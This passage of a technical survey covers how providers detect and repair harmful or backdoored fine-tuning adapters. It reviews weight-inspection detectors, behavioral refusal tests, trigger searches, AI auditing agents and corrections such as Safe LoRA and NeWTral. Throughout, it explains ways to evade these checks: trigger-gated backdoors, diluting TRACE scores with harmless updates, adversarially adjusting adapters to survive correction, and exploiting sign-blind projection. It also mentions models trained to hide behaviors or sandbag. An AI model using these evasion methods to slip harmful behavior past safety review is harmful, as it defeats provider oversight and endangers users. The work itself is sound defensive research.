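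This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the harmless adapters came from imitation and all the reversed ones from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognize DPO. The adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers got drift scores near the maximum, yet the model answered only 15.3% of harmful requests with them, compared with 11.2% with the harmless adapters and 26.6% with those trained to prefer harmful answers. The best control compares the two DPO groups, which the classifier also separated perfectly, but that test included only five adapters.

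When Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to the adapters made without training, the AUROC was zero because the classifier rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. However, those adapters made the model produce repetitive nonsense, which a provider would notice as soon as it ran the model. The result for AdaLoRA adapters is more worrying because they came from real training.

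Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, came closest to what a provider needs. Their method, TRACE, compares an unknown update with reference updates that the provider makes itself by training the same model on three kinds of data: harmful requests with answers that comply, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks. It averages the harmful updates into one reference, μ_harmful, and the other two kinds into another, μ_harmless. It then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the unknown update Δ:

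Δ ≈ c₁μ_harmful + c₂μ_harmless

score = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Neither c₁ nor c₂ can be negative. If the best fit uses 0.6 of the harmful average and 0.2 of the harmless one, the score is 0.75.

The researchers trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% harmful examples. The scores ranked the resulting updates almost exactly by their share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of at least 0.986. To check that the method wasn't only detecting harmful subject matter, they trained pairs of models on identical requests and changed only whether the answers complied or refused. The score distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.99. Its rank correlation with the attack success rate was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model.

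Bao and colleagues ran adapted versions of the earlier methods on the same updates. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Same kind of data as the references | Same requests, compliance or refusal | Different harmful data | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size alone | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Singular-value statistics, after Paul | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
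| Main directions, after Zhong and Raghunathan | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Classifier of Sun and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues built their classifier to find backdoors, and Zhong and Raghunathan meant theirs for a running model. Still, a provider would be badly wrong to assume that a backdoor detector would also catch a loss of refusals. An AUROC of 0.15 means that the backdoor classifier usually gave higher suspicion scores to the adapters trained to refuse than to the ones trained to comply.

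TRACE has the opposite weakness. On models with a backdoor that produced toxic text, its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually rated them as less harmful than clean models. Adding reference updates with the same type of backdoor raised the AUROC to only 0.72. A customer who wants the full model without refusals could therefore get past TRACE by making the harmful behavior depend on a trigger.

### Having a language model read the changes

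The detectors above output a score with no explanation. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a script summarize the weight difference on one page and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge it. The test models were versions of Google's small Gemma 3 270M model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

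The page has two tables of 40 rows. One lists the words that best match the main directions of the change throughout the model. The other covers only the feed-forward part of the last layer, which processes each word's numbers separately. The script takes the 115 words and fragments from a few sample answers, passes each through this part before and after fine-tuning, and lists the words whose scores rose most. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the score for "invalid" had risen at the word "test", which happened in none of 22 clean models. The reviewer also received the sample tasks and a brief explaining what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

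Among models with every layer fine-tuned, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored ones and 7 of 320 clean ones. It correctly described the change in all 40. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47, so it was relying on those rows. A simple script that looked for a new word in the web address also found 40 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 clean ones.

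The results were worse for changes that the page was not designed to show. The reviewer found 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra web request and none of the 12 that altered one character of the address. Another language model proposed other kinds of backdoor, and the reviewer found 2 of 16.

It flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut had trained updates only for the attention matrices, so the feed-forward part of the last layer was unchanged and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" on only seven of the 48 pages. The adapters did contain working backdoors, and finding most of them took little effort. When GPT-6 Astra read a comparison of the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the sample tasks, without the trigger, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and only one of 48 clean ones.

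### How 100% and zero can both be right

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifiers and Bulut's reviewer had different tasks. A classifier trained on a hundred labeled backdoors can use any numerical pattern that separates them from harmless adapters, even one that nobody understands. Bulut's reviewer had never seen a backdoored example and needed evidence it could read as words. The 48 adapters it missed might well have had singular values that would reveal the backdoor to a trained classifier, but nobody has reported running one on them.

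Labeled examples give the provider a real advantage only when it knows what to expect. It can make its own examples of common attacks, but the customer chooses the training method, the trigger and the harmful behavior. The classifiers' failures on AdaLoRA and on new triggers suggest that a customer could evade detection by accident with a modest change of method.

Perfect scores on small tests are also less conclusive than they look. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters could still have a false positive rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Paul's main test contained 11 adapters in total.

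None of these scores measures how a detector performs against a customer who knows how it works. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and Bulut all say they did not test this. Sun and colleagues did. They assumed that an attacker could train a similar detector on the same public data and adjust an adapter's weights to fool it. One version of the attack got past the real detector every time. It lowered the adapters' accuracy at classifying film reviews only from 97.1% to 96.9%, but it also reduced the share of inputs with the trigger on which their backdoors worked from 99.9% to 45.5%.

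The researchers regard the weaker backdoor as a considerable drawback for the attacker. The result should still alarm a provider, because the adapter passes inspection, performs its intended task and misbehaves almost half the time when triggered. The backdoor's success also varied greatly between adapters, so in some it probably remained mostly effective. An attacker could make several adapters and return the best one, although in offsite tuning they could compare them only on the released emulator.

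A simpler way to fool TRACE may be to add a large harmless update. Because the score is a ratio, this would lower it without removing the harmful update. In the earlier example, c₁ was 0.6 and c₂ was 0.2. Adding 2.2 times the harmless average would raise c₂ to 2.4 and cut the score from 0.75 to 0.20. The added update might restore some of the refusals, particularly if it included refusal training, so an attacker would have to find one that didn't restore them. For backdoors, the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that no detector, however good, can rule out every hidden one, at least in simple networks.

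### Screening 10,000 adapters

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful adapters are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector performs as well as Bulut's reviewer did on fully fine-tuned models. It would catch 40/47, or 85%, of the harmful adapters and wrongly flag 7/320, or 2.2%, of the harmless ones. On average:

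| Adapters | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 218.5 | 9,771.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 227 | 9,773 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged adapter in 27 would be harmful. If the provider rejected everything the detector flagged, it would turn away more than 200 honest customers to stop eight or nine dishonest ones, and would still miss one or two. The actual false positive rate could be as high as 4.07%, the upper limit Bulut calculated, which would mean about 407 false alarms.

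The false positive rate would have to be below 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. A provider would need to run a detector on about 3,500 harmless adapters with no false alarms to show that it was that good. That is more than ten times as many clean models as Bulut used to estimate the false positive rate, and 70 times as many as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used to test each classifier.

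The detector would still be useful for choosing which adapters to examine more closely, since testing 227 adapters thoroughly is much more practical than testing 10,000. The closer examination should use a different kind of evidence, because asking the same reviewer twice would remove few of the mistakes. Bulut's reviewer wrongly flagged seven clean models, and it flagged five of them again when given a different brief.

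These figures are only illustrative, since Bulut measured them on one kind of backdoor in a very small model and nobody knows what proportion of returned adapters would be harmful. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were harmful, about 81% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### Inspecting an adapter from offsite tuning

In Xiao and colleagues' design, the customer can return whole layers from both ends of the model, but the backdoor classifiers were built for low-rank updates. Sun and colleagues' classifier needs retraining whenever the shape of its input changes. TRACE is more flexible. Bao and colleagues used it with LoRA references to score fully fine-tuned models, and the scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.916 with the share of harmful examples. The scores also kept their order when computed from only some of a model's layers.

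Bulut's method could work even better on whole layers than it did on LoRA adapters, because whole layers include the feed-forward part of the last layer, so the table that was empty for those adapters would not be. It would be empty again if a customer returned only low-rank updates to the attention matrices. The brief is a bigger problem, because Bulut assumes that it is accurate. When the brief permitted the change of address, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models. In offsite tuning, the provider may know only what the customer says about the project, so it would need its own rule that no brief can override, such as a ban on adapters that weaken refusals.

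Harmful changes may be harder to detect in the bottom layers than in the top ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found much clearer evidence of a backdoor in layers 21 and 27 than in layers 3 and 9. Yet Lee and colleagues' experiment on the lowest layers suggests that a customer could do damage without changing the top ones.

A detector built from adapters trained in the full model might not recognize adapters trained on an emulator, because the two kinds of training can change the same weights in different directions. To address this, the provider can train its own reference adapters on the emulator it released. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight references of each of the three kinds worked nearly as well as 16, so this would take only 12 to 24 short training runs. However, if compression had already removed most of the emulator's refusals, the harmful references might barely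 differ from the others.

The provider would also have to label those reference adapters as harmful or harmless by plugging each one into the full model and measuring refusals. Otherwise it would train the detector to flag customers with bad intentions, even when their adapters don't work, and to miss harmless-looking adapters that do damage.

A careless hospital's adapter could be one of these. It would contain no harmful training for TRACE to find. If it weakened refusals, that would be because its changes combined with middle layers missing from the emulator. Those layers are not part of the adapter, so the weight difference alone cannot show the effect.

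## Experiments on testing the model with the adapter plugged in

Seeing how an adapter interacts with the full model's middle layers requires running the two together, which only the provider can do. The provider can plug the adapter in on a private machine, test the combined model for as long as it likes, and discard it if the answers are bad, before any user sees it.

The provider loses some of this advantage if it reveals the test requests or allows unlimited resubmissions. A customer who knows the requests can train the adapter to refuse those and answer others. With unlimited resubmissions, the customer learns from every rejection, and an adapter close to the passing threshold may eventually pass by luck.

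The experiments below used models that researchers fine-tuned directly, without an emulator. This matters less here than it did for weight inspection, because a behavioral test depends only on the finished model's answers. The same tests should work on adapters from offsite tuning, although the share that fail could be very different.

### A before-and-after test of refusals

The provider gives the full model a fixed set of harmful requests, first with its original layers and then with the customer's adapter, and compares how often the model complies. The test also needs harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous. Without them, an adapter that made the model refuse everything or produce nonsense would look safe.

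Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran this kind of test for the case of a provider whose customers mean no harm. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and gave each version the same 288 harmful requests. Two language models sorted the answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. In 84 of the 138 versions, the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for weakened refusals.

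Low-rank training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, but training on medical exam questions never did. This is mildly reassuring about the careless hospital, although patient records differ from exam questions and these models were trained without an emulator.

When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same data three times, changing only the random seed, the compliance rates typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. A provider that has cleared one adapter therefore can't assume that a retrained version is safe, even if the customer used the same data.

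The 10-point threshold served only to sort models into two groups, and it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to release a model. One version of Qwen3-14B counted as having kept its refusals even though its rate of compliance with the harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 11.1%.

### How much a test of 288 requests can show

Suppose a provider gets these invented results from 288 harmful requests:

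| | Does not comply with the adapter | Complies with the adapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not comply without it | 251 | 31 | 282 |
| Complies without it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 253 | 35 | 288 |

The compliance rate rises from 2.1% to 12.2%. Because both models received the same requests, the uncertainty depends mainly on the requests where their behavior differed. If b is the number that changed to compliance, c the number that changed the other way and n the total, then

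change = (b − c)/n = (31 − 2)/288 = 10.1 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6.3 to 13.8 points. The provider can be confident that the adapter weakened refusals, but not that it did so by more than 10 points. If the provider tested four times as many requests and got the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 8.2 and 11.9 points, which still includes 10.

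The provider therefore needs a rule for borderline results. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required the lower end of the interval to exceed 20 points before it counted a model with a planted behavior as different from an ordinary model. That rule suits a researcher who wants to be sure that a change is real. A provider deciding whether an adapter is safe should instead accept it only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. With a limit of 10 points, the adapter in the example would fail.

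Small changes are much harder to detect. Suppose an adapter raises the true compliance rate by one percentage point, with 1.5% of requests changing to compliance and 0.5% changing the other way. The provider would need about 1,600 requests to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero. Even if an adapter caused no new harmful answers in a test of 288 requests, it could still cause them on about 1% of similar requests.

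A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Fraser and colleagues put the same requests to the same models five times, at a level of randomness common in normal use. The scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When one fine-tuned model received a request for abuse aimed at Asian students, it reprimanded the user on one run and produced racist text on another. A provider should therefore test each request several times, because a user can repeat a request until the model gives a harmful answer.

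A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, could help decide which adapters to test most thoroughly. It takes less work than a full test because the model doesn't have to write answers and no judge has to grade them. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, at the point just before the answer begins. The more a version's refusals had weakened, the less clearly the probe separated the two kinds of request, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93 within each model. The probe can rank adapters for one full model, but the same reading can mean different compliance rates in different models.

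### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ordinary harmful requests reveal a general loss of refusals, but they can miss a backdoor entirely unless the test happens to include its trigger.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied a defender who has the adapter and the model but not the training data or the trigger. The provider in offsite tuning is in the same position. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels text as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip unauthorized instructions to an AI system. With a backdoored adapter, the filter labeled attacks as harmless when they contained a trigger phrase citing an internet standard. The backdoored filters were still about 95% accurate on ordinary text, much like the clean ones, so a normal accuracy test could not tell them apart.

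Lelle's behavioral detector places 21 candidate phrases, one at a time, in front of known attacks and records how often the filter lets the attacks through. It calculates the average rate across the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and the average. For one clean adapter, the highest rate was 2% and the average was close to zero. For an adapter with a partly effective backdoor, the highest rate was 53% and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 points. For a fully effective backdoor, the highest rate was 100% and the average was 30%, because several of the phrases resembled the trigger.

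The main test used 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones. The last column shows how many backdoored adapters the detector caught at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones.

| Phrases in the test | AUROC | Backdoored adapters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and similar phrases included | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger removed, similar phrases kept | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger and similar phrases removed, using the gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
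| Trigger and similar phrases removed, using the average | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

The adapters it missed all had backdoors that worked only some of the time. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only four clean adapters, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 53%.

The detector did much worse on a second trigger, a longer phrase made of common words. When none of the test phrases resembled this trigger, the gap was 2.9 points for a clean adapter and 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points for three backdoored ones, so it didn't distinguish them. The average flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right at the threshold. The perfect scores in the first experiment evidently depended on test phrases close to the trigger.

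Which similar phrases activate a backdoor also depends on the model. The backdoored Qwen adapters responded to most citations of the same series of internet standards as the one in the trigger. The most strongly backdoored adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded to almost any phrase starting with "per", the first word of the trigger. A backdoor trained on an emulator might likewise respond to different phrases once the adapter is plugged into the full model, though nobody appears to have tested this.

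Lelle also tried to detect the backdoors from the weights of the same 34 adapters. The best statistic measured how much the size of the update varied across the 196 matrices that each adapter changed. It separated all the backdoored adapters, including those the behavioral detector had missed, from the clean ones. Computing it took less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor and didn't require running the model. The behavioral detector needs the model to label 60 attacks with each of 21 phrases, or 1,260 one-word answers per adapter.

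The method that takes less compute did not work on other models. The table compares it with the behavioral detector, which used the threshold set on Qwen 1.5B and phrases similar to the trigger.

| Model | Weight statistic: AUROC | Behavioral detector: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 34 of 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 7 of 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 4 of 4 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random seed used in training affected the weight statistic more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 weight statistics caught only 9 of that model's 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. On the Llama model, a different statistic, the average size of the update, separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly, but Lelle had only three of each. Even on the original model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged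 every clean one at rank 32.

A provider could adapt the behavioral detector to refusals by putting candidate phrases in front of harmful requests and counting how often the model complies. With 288 requests and 21 phrases, this would take 6,048 full answers per adapter. Lelle's adapters gave one-word labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work on a chat model.

### AI agents as auditors

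Unlike a fixed test, an AI agent can adjust its questions as it learns about a model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 compare fine-tuned OpenAI models with the originals and give each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight of the models came from known attacks and five from harmless training. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

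| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The agent could often find a trigger or work out a code in the training data, then use it to question the model. In offsite tuning the provider doesn't have that data, so only the first two rows apply. If 10 of 10,000 returned adapters were harmful, an agent with the standard test would catch about two of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Egler and colleagues did not report results for an agent that had no training data but could both ask its own questions and run the standard test. Such an agent might do better.

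The attacks were also unusually hard to detect. The researchers chose attacks that could get past a filter on the training data, and several made the model harmful only when a request arrived in a particular form. A customer who trained on openly harmful examples would be much easier to catch, but one who expected the provider to test the adapter would have good reason to choose an attack like these.

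Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. For instance, a model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The study counted it as harmless because nobody had meant to weaken it, but a provider would want to know about those failures. The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because the 100 harmless audits behind it covered only five models.

An agent that could query both models and read the training data cost about $1 per audit, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues also had one agent review ten such audits and investigate further. It detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. This is a large improvement for perhaps $10 or $20 per model, but they did not test the combined method without access to the training data.

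Later experiments suggest that agents can find some hidden behavior without that data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used LoRA to give each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. After investigating a version, an agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the version, and 58.0% of the time when it could also use another model to write varied passages for the version to continue.

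Every version had a hidden behavior, so the experiment measured detection rates but not false alarms. An agent that has to make ten guesses would list ten suspicions even about a harmless adapter.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained a model to describe the behaviors it had learned from fine-tuning. They made hundreds of versions of one model with known behaviors, then trained a single extra adapter to make them describe their behavior when asked. With this adapter, an agent succeeded on 59% of its attempts on the AuditBench models. They also tested the adapter on nine models that looked normal on plain requests but answered harmful requests written in code. On average, 57.8% of attempts included a correct description of the problem among five guesses.

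This approach suits a provider that receives many adapters for the same full model, because it would train the extra adapter only once. False alarms could be a problem. When Shenoy and colleagues tested for models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of responses from two such models reported this behavior, but so did 15.8% of responses from models without it.

### Harms outside the test set

A test of harmful requests covers only the harms its designers thought of. An adapter could leave the model's refusals on that test unchanged and still make it recommend a particular drug or insert security flaws into code. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues address this by having a language model compare two models' answers and describe any consistent differences (*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026). Bulut's reviewer found most of the backdoored LoRA adapters this way.

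The provider can also compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next word, which may shift even when the answers stay the same. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses these shifts to work out what fine-tuning taught a model, and found hidden training goals in some cases where an earlier method had failed. The shifts can appear even in text unrelated to what the model was taught, so the provider doesn't have to guess the right subject first.

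Neither method shows whether a difference is harmful. A hospital's adapter, for example, should change how the model writes about medicine, so someone still has to judge whether the customer's project explains each change.

### Testing the version that people will use

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an adapter can behave well in one version of a model and badly in another. They advise testing an adapter in the exact configuration it will be used in, and again whenever that configuration changes. For the provider, that configuration includes the precision of the stored weights, how it plugs in the adapter, any other adapters it loads and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request).

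The settings that control randomness can also affect test results. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average with some randomness than with none, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. They recommend testing every setting that users can choose. Cao and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word, so tests like theirs could understate the risk in normal use.

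The released emulator differs from the full model far more than two configurations of the same model usually do. Finding no harmful behavior in the emulator therefore does not show that the full model is safe with the adapter plugged in, even if the customer tested carefully and reported honestly. The provider has to repeat the test on the full model.

An adapter that makes the emulator comply with harmful requests doesn't necessarily make the full model unsafe, since the harmful change may not carry over. The provider has its own copy of the emulator, so it can test the adapter in both models. If only the emulator complies, the provider still has reason to question the customer before accepting another adapter.

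## Correcting an adapter, or guarding the model around it

A provider that finds a problem in a returned adapter can fix it instead of rejecting it, by changing the adapter's weights to bring refusals back. It can also plug the adapter in unchanged and screen the model's inputs and outputs. Correction makes most sense when the customer is honest. For example, a hospital whose adapter weakened refusals by accident still wants the medical skill it trained.

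Defenses that act during training, such as mixing in examples of refusals, depend on the customer's cooperation. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such defense, which restricts training so that the update has almost no effect on how the model processes harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on school mathematics with this method had a harmful answer rate of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method. A provider that can't count on the customer to cooperate needs a correction that works on the finished adapter, without the customer's data.

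### Projecting an update onto a safety direction

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a correction that uses only weights the provider already has. It needs an aligned model, which has learned to refuse harmful requests, and an unaligned version of the same model, usually the pretrained one. For each layer that the customer changed, the provider takes four steps:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. This difference serves as the safety direction.
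2. Project the customer's update ΔW onto V, which keeps only the part of the update that lies along V. The projected update is CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

Suppose a layer has only two weights and V = (3, 4). The projection of an update is its inner product with V, divided by 25 and multiplied by V. For the update (2, −1), the inner product is 2, so the projection is (0.24, 0.32). The table shows three updates with a threshold of 0.35.

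| Update | Projection | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.89 | Keep (2, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.18 | Replace with (0.24, 0.32) |
| (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) | 1.00 | Keep (−3, −4) |

The update in the last row turns the aligned weights back into the unaligned ones, yet it passes the test, because the test ignores whether an update points along V or in the opposite direction. In a real layer, V is a large matrix that covers many directions, so the effect would be less clear-cut, but a customer who knew V could still try to exploit this weakness. Anyone can compute V for Llama, because Meta publishes both sets of weights, but a proprietary provider can keep its unaligned weights secret.

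Ordinary harmful training doesn't seem to produce updates like that, judging by the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original model had an attack success rate of 3.0%.

| Training data | Rate after fine-tuning | Rate after Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| About 50,000 general instructions | 86.7% | 6.7% |

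In the mixed case, Hsu and colleagues replaced the update in only seven layers, about 11% of them, and the model's score for summarizing conversations fell by less than one point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed corrections to about 35% of its layers, and its attack success rate fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The method also worked after training that changed all of the model's weights, so it should be usable on adapters made of whole layers.

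Lee and colleagues tested a similar projection on Llama-3.1-8B after harmful fine-tuning. Projecting every layer removed at least 83% of the update's size and restored the refusal rate to between 80% and 96%, compared with 92% to 96% for the original model. Shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction restored the rate to only 28% to 78%, so the safety direction did contribute to the recovery. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, however, the model refused at most 4% of harmful requests, so a provider can't assume that a threshold that works for one model will work for another. Projecting every layer avoids having to choose a threshold, but it could also remove much of what an honest customer trained into the adapter.

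A gentler version, *CSULoRA* (2026), keeps the part of the update that fits V and shrinks the rest according to how poorly it fits. It shares Safe LoRA's main assumption, that V represents safety, but V also contains everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as how to hold a conversation.

### Learning the correction from examples

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained neural networks to correct adapters. They made pairs of adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned only from data about the field, while its partner also learned from safety examples. Their system, NeWTral, learned to move a field-only adapter's weights closer to those of its safety-trained partner. It can correct a new adapter without any training data.

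Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the attack success rate averaged 69.8% with the field-only adapters and 1.4% with the safety-trained ones. All seven were pretrained base models that had not been trained to refuse, so the gap does not show how much an adapter damages an aligned model. In a separate comparison on an instruction-tuned model, the rate with field-only adapters was 54.1%. This setup is closer to a provider's situation, although the figure may partly reflect weaknesses the model already had.

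NeWTral lowered the average rate on the seven base models to about 13%. Accuracy on questions about the adapters' fields fell by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the safety-trained adapters. The system blends the outputs of a network that makes small corrections and one that makes large corrections, and sets the mix separately for each matrix. Using only the large corrections would have lowered accuracy by 23.0 points, because they pushed every adapter toward nearly the same weights and erased much of the difference between, for example, a medical adapter and a legal one.

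The results were weaker for adapters that other people had made. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from a public website, including five designed to remove refusals. NeWTral reduced the share of coherent harmful answers from 49.2% to 34.9%, but two of the adapters became more harmful, by 4 and 6 points. Adapters trained on an emulator might also differ from NeWTral's training examples, so a provider would benefit from making its own training pairs with the emulator it released.

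In the same study, Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate on base models only from 71.4% to 53.7%. The researchers attribute this to different fields needing different corrections. The changes that made adapters for two different fields safe were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. This is a good reason to doubt that one safety direction can repair every adapter.

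However, the comparison also put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage. Projection usually shrinks an update, which moves the model back toward its original state. This restores refusals only if the original model refused harmful requests, and a base model doesn't. Even with an aligned, instruction-tuned model, CSULoRA lowered the rate only from 54.1% to 43.6%.

### Adding a patch to the model

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, described a correction that leaves the customer's adapter unchanged and adds a small patch beside it. They ran an aligned model on harmful and harmless prompts and averaged its internal states for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction v. The patch changes a weight matrix W by

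ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. The effect is to amplify whatever part of the matrix's output lies along v. If v = (1, 0), λ = 0.2 and the output for some input is (3, 4), the patched output is (3.6, 4). Like the safety changes that the teams behind EnchTable and SafeGene moved between related models, one patch can serve every adapter for the same full model.

The main test used eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, nearly all of them public fine-tuned versions. Han and Takahashi scored safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The original model scored 55.8, and the eight related models averaged 50.9, which is 4.9 points lower. The patch raised that average by 8.5 points to 59.3, above the original's score. The eight models' score for answering harmless requests fell by 2.1 points, and their general knowledge score stayed the same.

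The side effects were larger in bigger models. For four fine-tuned versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general knowledge by 2.5.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. When Han and Takahashi used one judge instead of a majority vote, the effect on safety sometimes changed from a gain to a loss.

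### Accidents and deliberate attacks

A malicious customer who knows that the provider corrects adapters may train one to survive the correction. Hsu and colleagues tested their method on openly harmful training data but not against this kind of attacker, and they acknowledged that someone who knew the method might get around it.

Lee and colleagues did test such attackers, against a simpler correction that deletes the two strongest singular directions of each update. It restored refusals to between 76% and 100% on four models after short training runs that changed only the attention matrices. When they trained all the main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B for longer, the corrected model refused only 34% of harmful requests after eight passes through the data. An attacker who spread the change evenly across all the available directions defeated the correction completely.

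The projection based on Safe LoRA still repaired those spread-out updates, with refusal rates of 94% to 98%. Shrinking the updates also worked, and the attacker had designed them to beat a different correction. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the projection would handle an attack aimed at Safe LoRA itself.

Safe LoRA also has trouble with backdoors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to adapters with a backdoor that removed refusals. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters complied with every harmful request containing the trigger, both before and after the correction. Attack success rates also stayed high on all the other models except Qwen.

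Arazzi and colleagues showed that NeWTral fails against an attacker who has a copy of it. They adjusted an adapter so that NeWTral's correction would produce the harmful weights. The resulting model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% when NeWTral corrected the unadjusted adapter. A provider could make the attack harder by keeping its version of NeWTral private. It could also try to detect the attack from the direction in which an adapter had moved. The adjusted adapters had moved in roughly the opposite direction to the correction, whereas adapters retrained with safety data had moved with it. The researchers did not build a detector to test this.

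Han and Takahashi used only fixed prompts and did not test an attacker who adapts to the patch. Some of their models came from developers who had removed refusals on purpose, but those developers weren't trying to defeat this correction. They also warn that reversing the patch's sign could weaken refusals, which gives a provider a reason not to share the patch.

A provider could limit which layers customers may change, rather than correcting an adapter. Lee and colleagues froze the lowest 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and trained the rest on 100 examples. When five of the examples were harmful, the partly frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% when they froze nothing. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing layers would protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but a malicious customer can include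 more.

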